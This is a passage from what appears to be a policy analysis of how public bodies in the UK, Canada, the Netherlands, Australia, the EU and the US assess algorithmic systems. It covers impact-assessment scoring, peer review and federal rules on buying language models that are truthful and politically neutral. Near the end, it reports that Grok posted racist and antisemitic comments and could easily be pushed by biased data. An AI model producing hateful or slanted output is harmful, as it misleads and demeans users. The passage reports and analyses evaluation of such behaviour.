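NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues give a fuller defence in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

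The longer-term results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that in the years before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, which does not show the lasting fall of about half that the simulation had predicted. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, so it is not possible to tell from these figures whether the scheme saves lives.

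By then the service had commissioned a formal review. In April 2025, PSC Support and six other patient groups asked it to reconsider how the formula treats age and to include quality of life. Their response describes a patient who had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. The score counts only survival, so the prospect of improving that patient's daily life would not raise it.

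PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement, describes the review's draft recommendations, which include a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would also get a calculator to see their priority and a right to appeal. The charity welcomed the recommendations but complained that the service had not made some changes it had agreed to more than five years earlier. It also wanted doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because this has let them help some PSC patients whom the national scheme disadvantages.

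A score based on need would reverse the value judgement made in 2015. The change could affect many patients less than this suggests, because the present score already ranks them mainly by need. Changing how age affects the score may make more difference.

In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. The bulletin also reports that the service has recruited patient partners for its organ advisory groups and changed the rules to require their attendance for a quorum.

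## Canada and the Netherlands: impact assessments, advisory panels and sign-off

The public bodies in the earlier cases each arranged their own review of a single system, but Canada's federal government has a standing procedure. Before a department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, officials fill in a scored questionnaire. The score determines how much outside review the system needs and how senior its approver must be. Dutch public bodies can use a guided discussion with no score, and a Dutch non-profit convenes panels to judge disputed choices.

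### Which systems Canada's rules cover

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The secretariat supports the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is managed. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments to the directive, in June 2025, were meant partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring.

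The directive applies when a system helps make an administrative decision that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score or a summary and leave the final decision to the officer. It also includes pilots whose outputs affect real people, so a live trial like Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been covered.

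About 97 institutions have to comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency does not, because of the law that created it, and the directive does not apply to national security systems. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that directs people to government websites. It is less clear whether it covers the benefits chatbot described earlier, which a claimant asks about a cut to her payments. That chatbot makes no decisions, but its answer could affect whether she appeals.

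### How the questionnaire produces a level

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about the measures that reduce it. Officials complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the department publishes the final results.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
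|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A system's score, as a percentage of the 169 available points, determines its level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV anything higher.

These weights are value judgements. The 20 impact questions cover people's rights, dignity, health and income, but together they count for slightly less than the questions on data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31% and be placed in Level II. No real system would score this way, since a project that could do serious harm would normally score points in other areas too. But an official who fills in the form adopts the secretariat's view of how much sensitive data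 matters compared with harm to people, and has no reason to notice.

If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for the questions on risk reduction, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 96 risk points, or 57%, is at Level III. If the department earns 62 points for risk reduction, the score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system moves to Level II, but with 61 points it stays at Level III.

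Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points. A department could score nothing for consultation and still earn the full deduction, because the other 67 points are 87% of the total. The scoring rule therefore reflects a value judgement that good record-keeping can make up for a failure to ask the people affected.

When officials do not know the answer to a question, the government tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the questions on risk reduction, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it makes a system look safer when officials cannot answer the risk questions. The problem is probably worst in the first assessment, when the team knows least about the system and uses the level to plan its review.

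### Facts and value judgements in an assessment

In this hypothetical assessment, a department wants a predictive tool to choose which benefit claims an officer should check for fraud. The table shows how the two kinds of answer mix. Its topics come from the government's questionnaire, but the answers are invented.

| Topic | Answer | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed the system | An outside supplier | A fact |
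| Whether it keeps learning during use | No | A fact |
| Whether it uses personal information | Yes | A fact |
| Why the department wants to automate | To clear a backlog | A value judgement about what matters most |
| Effect on claimants' economic interests | Moderate | A value judgement based on facts |
| Whether the effects can be reversed | Yes, the department pays any arrears | A fact about the money and a value judgement about the rest |
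| Whom the department consulted | Lawyers and privacy officials | A fact that reflects an earlier choice |

The answer "moderate" involves a value judgement. The department may know that a check delays payment by six weeks on average, but no data can settle whether six weeks without income is a moderate or a high impact. A claimant with no savings would probably answer differently from an official. Paying the arrears later does not restore a tenancy that the claimant has lost in the meantime.

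Such answers can decide who approves the system. If the tool scores 84 points, it is at 49.7%, which puts it in Level II. Reading one or two adjectives differently could add two points, which would take it to 50.9% and into Level III, where the rules are much stricter.

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed the reasons for automation among the directive's challenges and risks. The Canadian government added questions about those reasons only in April 2023. Amsterdam's critics wanted the reasons debated before the city began building. Canadian officials must now write down their reasons at the design stage, but they are the same officials who propose the project.

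The government's description of the question areas covers performance targets, bias and protected characteristics, but not the balance between false alarms and misses. Two departments could buy the same fraud tool, set thresholds of 50% and 9%, and give the same answers to most of the questions. In the 1,000-case example, the 50% threshold led to nobody being investigated, while the 9% threshold led to investigations of 400 people.

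### What each level requires

The table combines the peer-review rules in force since the 2025 amendments with the other main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
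| Who decides each case | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Who approves the system | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department. From Level II upwards, the department must also give an individual explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service.

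The gap in the bottom row is surprising because a Level II system can have moderate effects on people's rights or income. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposals from the review that led to the 2025 amendments, would have filled it. The proposed text has the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme approve Level I and II systems, gives the public notice at every level, and keeps the same approvers for the two highest levels.

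Naming an approver at Levels I and II is an improvement on Allegheny County, where the ACLU could not name any official who had taken responsibility for the rules that turned scores into recommendations. But the assistant deputy minister who gives the approval is also responsible for completing the assessment. The same person would describe the risks, accept them and answer for the programme's results, so the approval would show who is responsible but would not be an independent check.

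The requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Allegheny's screeners always made the final decision, but they still investigated more than half of the families the tool had flagged by mistake.

### What Canada's peer reviewers see

Peer reviewers see much more of a system than most of the reviewers in the earlier cases did. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends that departments give them the completed assessment, bias test results, a summary of consultation feedback and, where possible, access to the model. It also suggests providing documents on the other models the developers considered, which would have let Dare and Gambrill compare Allegheny's household rule with an alternative.

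Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, although a department can accept a combination of education and experience instead. The guide calls for ethical as well as technical expertise. Departments should allow one to three months for the review. The reviewers first check that the department has answered the questionnaire accurately. If they find errors that affect the answers, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They then look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security and several other areas.

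The guide also treats earlier involvement in a project, a professional relationship with the department and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest. If the department cannot resolve a conflict, it should not hire the reviewer. Both of Allegheny's ethics reviewers were part of the winning consortium, and under the guide that would have needed at least an explanation.

The reviewers sort their findings into major and minor issues. Minor issues do not undermine a system's overall quality, and the guide's examples include the "use of different metrics or testing". For a predictive tool, it is a mistake to class the choice of metrics as minor. In Amsterdam, the choice of fairness measure determined which group the tool seemed to be biased against. A reviewer who thinks a department has chosen the wrong measure is questioning what the department means by fair treatment, which is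 a major issue.

The department chooses its own reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. It presents the report and its response to the assistant deputy minister before launch. It must also publish the report, or a plain-language summary if there are security, privacy or intellectual property concerns. The government encourages but does not require it to publish the response, so readers may learn what the experts objected to but not why the department went ahead.

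Peer reviewers' first task is to confirm a system's level, so they can correct officials who place a Level III system in Level II. But Level I systems get no peer review, so if officials underestimate a Level II system's risks and place it in Level I, no reviewer will catch the mistake. The incentive to score low may also be strongest here, because the department avoids review altogether.

### What the federal register shows about compliance

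In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and found few completed impact assessments. It also cites a count by the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment.

That figure is not a compliance rate. Four per cent of 303 is about 12 tools, which would mean 40% compliance if the directive applied to only 30 of the tools, and 6% if it applied to 200. Many government tools do not need an assessment. About 86% of the systems in the federal register are for the government's own employees, and many of them translate, search or summarise documents. Of all the systems in the register, 44% are still in development, so their final assessments may not be due yet. The register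 also includes the Canada Revenue Agency's tool for detecting fraudulent transactions, although the agency is exempt from the directive.

Departments decide, with legal advice, whether the directive applies to their systems. This is a problem when a register entry omits the decision, because readers cannot tell an exempt system from one whose department ignored the rules. If every entry stated the decision and the reason for it, anyone could count the missing assessments.

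Some entries describe tools that clearly involve value judgements. One system helps the employment department identify Employment Insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If staff skip the cases it identifies, some people will miss a correction they were owed, and somebody has to decide how often that is acceptable. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search tool draws on 28 banks of personal information and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags.

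The register has gaps too. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, although they acknowledge that it may be listed under another name. They studied what departments disclosed, not how the systems work, so staff may have received training that the entries do not mention. Much of the study also depends on the researchers' interpretation of short descriptions.

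Enforcement is also uncertain. The 2023 directive allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considered appropriate, but the 2024 proposals dropped the section on consequences. Using Canada's rules as an example, Mabkhout argues in *Directive* that government directives in general lack truly binding legal status. If so, a claimant may find it hard to rely on a department's failure to complete an assessment.

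### The Dutch assessment as a discussion

Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. A public body using it brings together officials from different professions, such as lawyers, data scientists, managers and policy specialists. They answer the assessment's questions as a group, and it produces no score.

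The discussion has four parts. In the first, the group discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, including the problem it should solve, the public values at stake and the legal basis. The second covers the data that goes into the system, then the algorithm itself. The third covers how staff will use the output, what role people will have in decisions and how the organisation will monitor the results.

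In the last part, the group identifies which fundamental rights the system could affect, whether specific laws protect them and how serious the interference would be. It then considers what the organisation hopes to achieve, whether the system would achieve it, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

This order affects how staff would review the invented fraud tool. A Canadian official can record a "moderate" effect on income and move on to the next question, while a Dutch group has to ask whether random checks or a clearer application form would find or prevent enough of the same errors. If a lawyer and a data scientist disagree, the organisation learns that the choice is contested, which a single score can hide.

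But the participants are mostly officials, and they may all want the project to succeed. Their discussion also has no automatic consequences, whereas in Canada the score can require a review by outside experts or approval by someone more senior. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check, but its elected council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

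### A Dutch panel judges which characteristics are acceptable

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, convenes panels for questions that a public body cannot settle with tests. The panels publish their opinions with reasons, so other organisations can use them in similar cases. Meuwese and colleagues call this "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence.

In 2023 one panel considered the characteristics that Rotterdam had used between 2017 and 2021 to select welfare recipients for re-examination. It concluded that a city could use risk profiling for this purpose, but only under strict conditions. It then accepted or rejected individual characteristics and gave its reasons. The panel preferred methods that people can explain and advised against more complex ones.

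Its most useful conclusion was that the purpose of the re-examination affects which characteristics are acceptable. The city should use fewer characteristics if it mainly distrusts recipients and looks for fraud than if it wants to find people who need help.

The cost ratio helps to explain why. A false alarm in a fraud check means an official questions an honest person about their private life, while in an offer of help it may mean only an unnecessary letter. The same prediction can therefore justify different actions. A city could abuse this reasoning by describing a fraud check as a service, so a reviewer would need to know what happens after the tool selects someone.

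Rotterdam had stopped using its model in 2021, so the panel could not change how the city treated the people it had already selected. The opinion was more useful to cities still considering such tools. It also gave them published reasons for accepting or rejecting a particular characteristic, which neither a Canadian score nor a private discussion among officials provides.

### Australia and the European Union

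Australia's impact assessment tool focuses more on the official who will use the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, a section of the tool's guidance, lists points for agencies such as whether the decision-maker can override the system, what that person needs to know about its limits, and what records to keep of their reasoning. Such records would have helped in Allegheny County, where researchers had to infer from a software fault how much screeners relied on the score. However, the guidance says only that agencies "should consider" these mechanisms.

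Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry out an impact assessment for most kinds of high-risk AI system they use. Each assessment will have to describe how and how often the body plans to use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Public bodies will have to notify the national regulator of the results but will not need its approval. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

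### Form-filling or a record of responsibility

Das and colleagues warn that documents like Canada's register could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". The same criticism applies to the questionnaire, because officials can complete all 106 questions without discussing how many honest claimants they are willing to investigate. The resulting percentage also makes the assessment look more exact than it is.

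Defenders of Canada's assessments can reply that most public bodies used to keep no record. When Brauneis and Goodman asked American agencies about their algorithms, most had nothing documenting the problem the model was meant to solve. A Canadian assessment states which assistant deputy minister is responsible and why the department is automating. A high score also requires the department to bring in outside experts and have a human make the decision.

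Both sides have a point, but the defence is much stronger for Levels III and IV than for Level I, where one official may assess a system that no outsider will examine. It also works better for answers that outsiders can check. If a department writes that the effects of its tool are reversible, a journalist or claimant can later find people for whom they were not, but nobody can test a total score of 49.7% in the same way.

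Canada could fix much of this without lengthening the form. Departments could attach a table like the one in the 1,000-case example, showing the number of people flagged, false alarms and misses at three or four thresholds. The approver could then sign next to the chosen row. Once the test results exist, a data scientist could make the table quickly. For systems that do not flag cases, the approver could sign a set of sample outputs instead.

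Under the 2024 proposals, departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the system, and could use these records to check their earlier answers. If officers overrode a third of the fraud tool's flags, or claimants regularly complained of lost tenancies, the official who had called the effects "moderate" would have to defend that answer or change it.

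## United States: federal buyers check language models for truthfulness and neutrality

A Canadian department describes its own system when it fills in an impact assessment, but an American agency that buys a language model has to ask the seller, because the developer made most of the important choices before the agency was involved. Since December 2025, federal agencies have had to ask whether the model is truthful and whether it is politically neutral. Truthfulness is largely a question of fact, while what counts as neutral is a value judgement. Contracting officers, who write and sign government contracts, do much of the work of applying that judgement.

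### The two principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

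This last exception makes part of the neutrality rule about disclosure. The order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. A developer that published a slanted instruction could therefore argue that it had complied. An unintended slant from the training data would not break this part of the rule either. But the order also requires the model to be a neutral tool, with no exception for disclosed or accidental slants, so a reviewer cannot tell from the order alone whether such a model is acceptable.

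Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules in December. His memorandum M-26-04 (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*) requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. It also exempts models under free, open-source licences, though agencies should still check these models before use. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

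### What buyers must ask for, and what they may ask for

Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model.

| Required item | What it can tell a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the developer permits and forbids |
| Model, system or data card | Usually a summary of the training, known risks and test scores |
| Resources for users | How the developer expects people to use the model |
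| Feedback mechanism | Where users can report answers that violate the principles |

Of the four items, only the card is likely to describe how the model behaves, and the memorandum does not require it to include a test of political neutrality. So a vendor could supply all four without giving the agency any evidence about neutrality.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use seems to need it, for example when the public will use the model. It may ask for:

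- the standing instructions, especially on what the model should do when information is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answer that filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- details of any training outside the United States, and of changes made to comply with foreign rules
- any changes that a reseller made to the developer's model.

The standing instructions would often be the most useful of these. A contracting officer reviewing the benefits chatbot described earlier might learn from them how the vendor wanted it to answer a claimant who asks whether a benefit cut was fair. The officer probably would not learn this from the four required items alone.

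Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's answers. This probably weakens the review only slightly, since a contracting officer could not detect a political slant by reading billions of numbers. It matters more that the memorandum does not require agencies to test a model with their own questions before buying it.

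### How far the review depends on the vendor

The law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memorandum only requires vendors to tell the agency how they built, trained and modified their models, and does not prohibit any particular model. The agency must then use this information to decide whether a model complies.

Many vendors know little about the model they sell. Agencies often buy through resellers or firms that build a model into a larger product, and Vought acknowledges that vendors further from the developer generally have less information. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under a draft contract clause from March 2026, the company would have been responsible for the developer of the underlying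 model, although its only agreement with that developer was standard terms it could not negotiate. A contracting officer would rely on the small company's account of what a much larger company had told it.

Vendors have a reason to report accurately. Agencies must make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. In that case, the executive order also makes the vendor pay for removing the model. According to Mondaq, a false claim of compliance could also expose a contractor to triple damages. These penalties discourage lying, but they do little when a vendor honestly reports a weak test or doesn't know its model is slanted.

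### The Energy Department writes a definition that someone can test

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026, requires the office that wants a system to complete an impact assessment and classify the system as low, moderate or high impact. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before the department awards the contract. As in Canada, riskier systems need approval from more senior or more specialised people.

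The department's standard contract clause also defines neutrality more clearly. The system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. Testers can check this by comparing how a model treats opposing views.

However, this definition can conflict with truthfulness. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the truthful answer is no, which puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage. Any sensible official would want that answer, but the clause lists the two principles without ranking them. Cases with less settled evidence would be harder, because somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough for the model to stop presenting two sides, and the clause does not assign that decision to anyone.

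The contractor tests its own model for bias, repeats the checks at least once a year unless the government specifies otherwise, and provides a summary if the government requests one. The clause describes the test questions as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it is unclear who chooses them. This matters because a vendor that chooses the questions can leave out topics on which its model does badly. An official who never requests the summary could also accept the model without seeing any results.

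The instructions do not yet cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Laboratory staff are among the people most likely to try new models.

### The General Services Administration drops the neutrality duty

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government can buy through, so its standard terms affect many more purchases than a single department's terms do. It published a draft clause for AI systems in March 2026 and a revised draft in June. It issued the final version on 28 September and made it mandatory for new GSA solicitations from 19 October.

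| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | The system must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | The same, with a ban on adding partisan bias through training data or instructions | No general duty |
| Truthfulness | Must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Must be truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
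| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The March draft would also have let agencies use a model for "any lawful government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The proposal followed a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then barred federal agencies from using the company's products, the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that, after an appeals court ruled in the case, a group of former officials urged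 it in October 2026 to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticised the June draft, and their complaints included the unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause gives vendors much of what they wanted. It replaces the whole set of neutrality requirements with a single duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, 2026, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*). The clause also applies only where the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. If the GSA ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value.

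The government nevertheless kept the right to judge whether a model is politically biased. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The contractor has seven days to report any material change that makes the model more biased or less truthful. It must also provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles.

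The final clause is easier for vendors to sign because they no longer promise that a model is neutral, but it makes the value judgement harder to find. The June draft at least stated a standard that vendors and the public could dispute. Under the final clause, the standard depends on which tests officials choose to run, and officials can suspend a model without first showing that it failed a test.

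The GSA clause does not replace the executive order or the budget office's memorandum, so agencies still have to apply both principles. A contracting officer who uses the GSA's wording might therefore need to add terms to comply with the memorandum. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that the GSA plans to add the clause to its long-term supply contracts and that formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording could change again.

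### The Defense Department's templates

The Defense Department issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to choose which information to request, the second lists what vendors should submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Officials can adapt all three to the risk of the purchase.

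If an answer appears to violate the principles, the department can send the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. This is useful because it gives both sides a specific answer to argue about, but it only helps once the model is in use and someone has noticed the answer. Users are much more likely to report a strange remark about politics than a subtle slant that is visible only by comparing hundreds of answers.

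The department had planned a more demanding check. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for purchases. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called this deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". According to Harper and MeriTalk, the October guidance instead relies mainly on documents from contractors.

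Because officials can tailor the templates, they can ask more about a public chatbot than about a tool that summarises maintenance logs. Two offices could also set different standards for the same model. Lyskawa (November 2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller companies from bidding.

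### How developers test for political even-handedness

Both the budget office and the Energy Department mention "prompt pairs" as a way to test neutrality. A tester writes two requests that are identical except for their political direction, gives both to the model and compares the answers.

For the benefits chatbot, one request might be "Write a paragraph arguing that the cut to housing benefit was fair", and the other might be the same request with "unfair" in place of "fair". Suppose the model answers the first with a confident paragraph containing three pieces of evidence, and the second with two vague sentences and a warning that many people disagree. Each answer does roughly what the user asked, so a reviewer would notice the slant only by comparing the two.

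A grader, often another language model, then scores the pair. It may consider whether the answers are similar in length, quality of evidence and willingness to help. Testers usually count refusals separately, because a model that refused both requests would be even-handed but useless. They may also count how often answers acknowledge the other side.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. On Anthropic's scale for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two of Anthropic's own models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, which is a conflict of interest, although it also tried other graders, including GPT-5.

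A month earlier, for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions with varying degrees of political slant and checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting the model's own political opinions or covering only one side. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

The 89% in one document and the 0.01% in the other measure different things, so both developers could be right. Anthropic's 89% comes from a test made up entirely of political requests, while the 0.01% also counts ChatGPT's answers about other subjects, such as recipes or computer code, which most of its users ask about. Including these harmless answers makes the rate of bias very small. Amsterdam's fairness measure has a similar weakness.

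A single score also doesn't show whether a model favours one party. If a model treats 90 out of 100 pairs evenly, the other 10 might all favour the same party or might split five and five. An agency could reasonably prefer a model with 10 uneven pairs, split equally between the parties, over a model with six that all favour one party. The budget office's memorandum sets no pass mark, so whoever reads the score must decide how much unevenness to accept and whether its direction matters.

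In some disputes, the evidence for one side is much stronger. A truthful model should write a stronger case for that side, and a test that rewards equal answers would penalise the model for being accurate. Whoever chooses the topics has to decide which questions are open enough to include in the test.

The government could run such tests itself. In March 2026 the GSA announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to evaluate models and write guidelines and checklists for agencies. In *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, FedScoop could not establish whether the tests would look for ideological bias. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results.

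### The Grok review

The government appears to have done its own assessment of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and found it inadequate. The GSA had agreed in September 2025 to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, two months after the chatbot posted racist and antisemitic comments online.

The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* summarises early 2026 reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* on the GSA's serious concerns about Grok. According to the article, a GSA report found that biased data or outside interference could too easily influence the chatbot. Ed Forst, the head of the GSA, raised safety concerns that reached the White House, and the president's chief of staff called a senior xAI executive.

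The public knows about this review only from press reports, which omit the questions the testers asked, how Grok compared with other models on the same tests and what score would have been acceptable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the GSA applied the neutrality principle, found a security weakness or did both. The reported concern sounds closer to security, since a model that people can push into extreme answers is a risk whatever its usual politics.

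Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test but still worried the GSA, possibly because the test's paired requests show how a model responds to ordinary political questions, not what happens when somebody deliberately feeds it biased material. A contracting officer who received only the 96% figure would have had little reason to object.

The finding had a limited effect. In May 2026 xAI became one of seven companies whose AI the Defense Department used on its classified networks, according to Reuters, and the department also had a $200 million deal with xAI. Elsewhere, federal staff hardly used Grok. Reuters found more than 400 entries naming a vendor in the government's 2025 records of AI use, of which three involved Grok or xAI and 234 involved OpenAI's technology. Reuters' sources gave simple explanations for this, such as staff preferring other models. The GSA's review should not be credited,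 because the records describe 2025 and the concerns became public in 2026.

The Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the few known users, began a Grok pilot at the end of June 2025. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* reports that more than six months later, the department's inventory still listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as in progress. Staff were already using the chatbot to answer questions, summarise information and create documents. A review that finishes after people start using a system cannot protect those first users, though the risks of a small pilot may be modest. The department's May 2026 instructions would not clearly prevent a repeat, because they exclude the type of contract under which a contractor runs Livermore.

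A coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups asked the budget office to remove Grok, a chatbot the administration had promoted, from federal agencies. The coalition argued that using Grok was inconsistent with the administration's Executive Order 14319.

### Whether "ideological" has a testable meaning

The government first points to cases in which a developer's social aims seem to have made a model less accurate. The order cites one AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them, and another that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. The government also argues that it is deciding what to buy with public money, not telling companies what to sell to the public, and that any careful buyer would want to know whether a product distorts facts.

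This is a strong argument for checking accuracy. Anyone can compare a picture of a medieval pope with the historical record, whatever they think about diversity. The second example is also testable, because a reviewer can enter both prompts and see whether one succeeds and the other fails. Even Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that objected to the principles, agrees that the government should evaluate models for bias.

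She objects to the word "ideological", which she told FedScoop "could mean very different things to different people" (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She worries that officials could decide that certain content is ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the principles in the March draft "meaningless". He considers the final clause much better, but thinks an official could still use its wording to put political pressure on a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement is, both technically and in a contract.

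The order's wording partly supports the critics. It describes DEI as a destructive ideology and counts the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of it. If a user asks why women earn less than men on average, a model might answer that hours and occupations explain much of the gap, while researchers disagree about how much of the rest is due to discrimination. One reviewer could praise this answer for acknowledging uncertainty, while another could object that it introduced an ideological concept the user had not mentioned. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement, because they would be applying the same rule to the same answer.

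Defenders could reply that contracts often contain vague terms, such as "reasonable efforts", whose meaning people work out case by case. The Defense Department's notices could help clarify "ideological" in this way if the department published the disputed answers and its decisions, as the Dutch panels do with their opinions. Vendors would then learn what officials mean by the term, and the public could see whether officials treated left and right slants alike. If the notices stay private, each office may develop its own definition.

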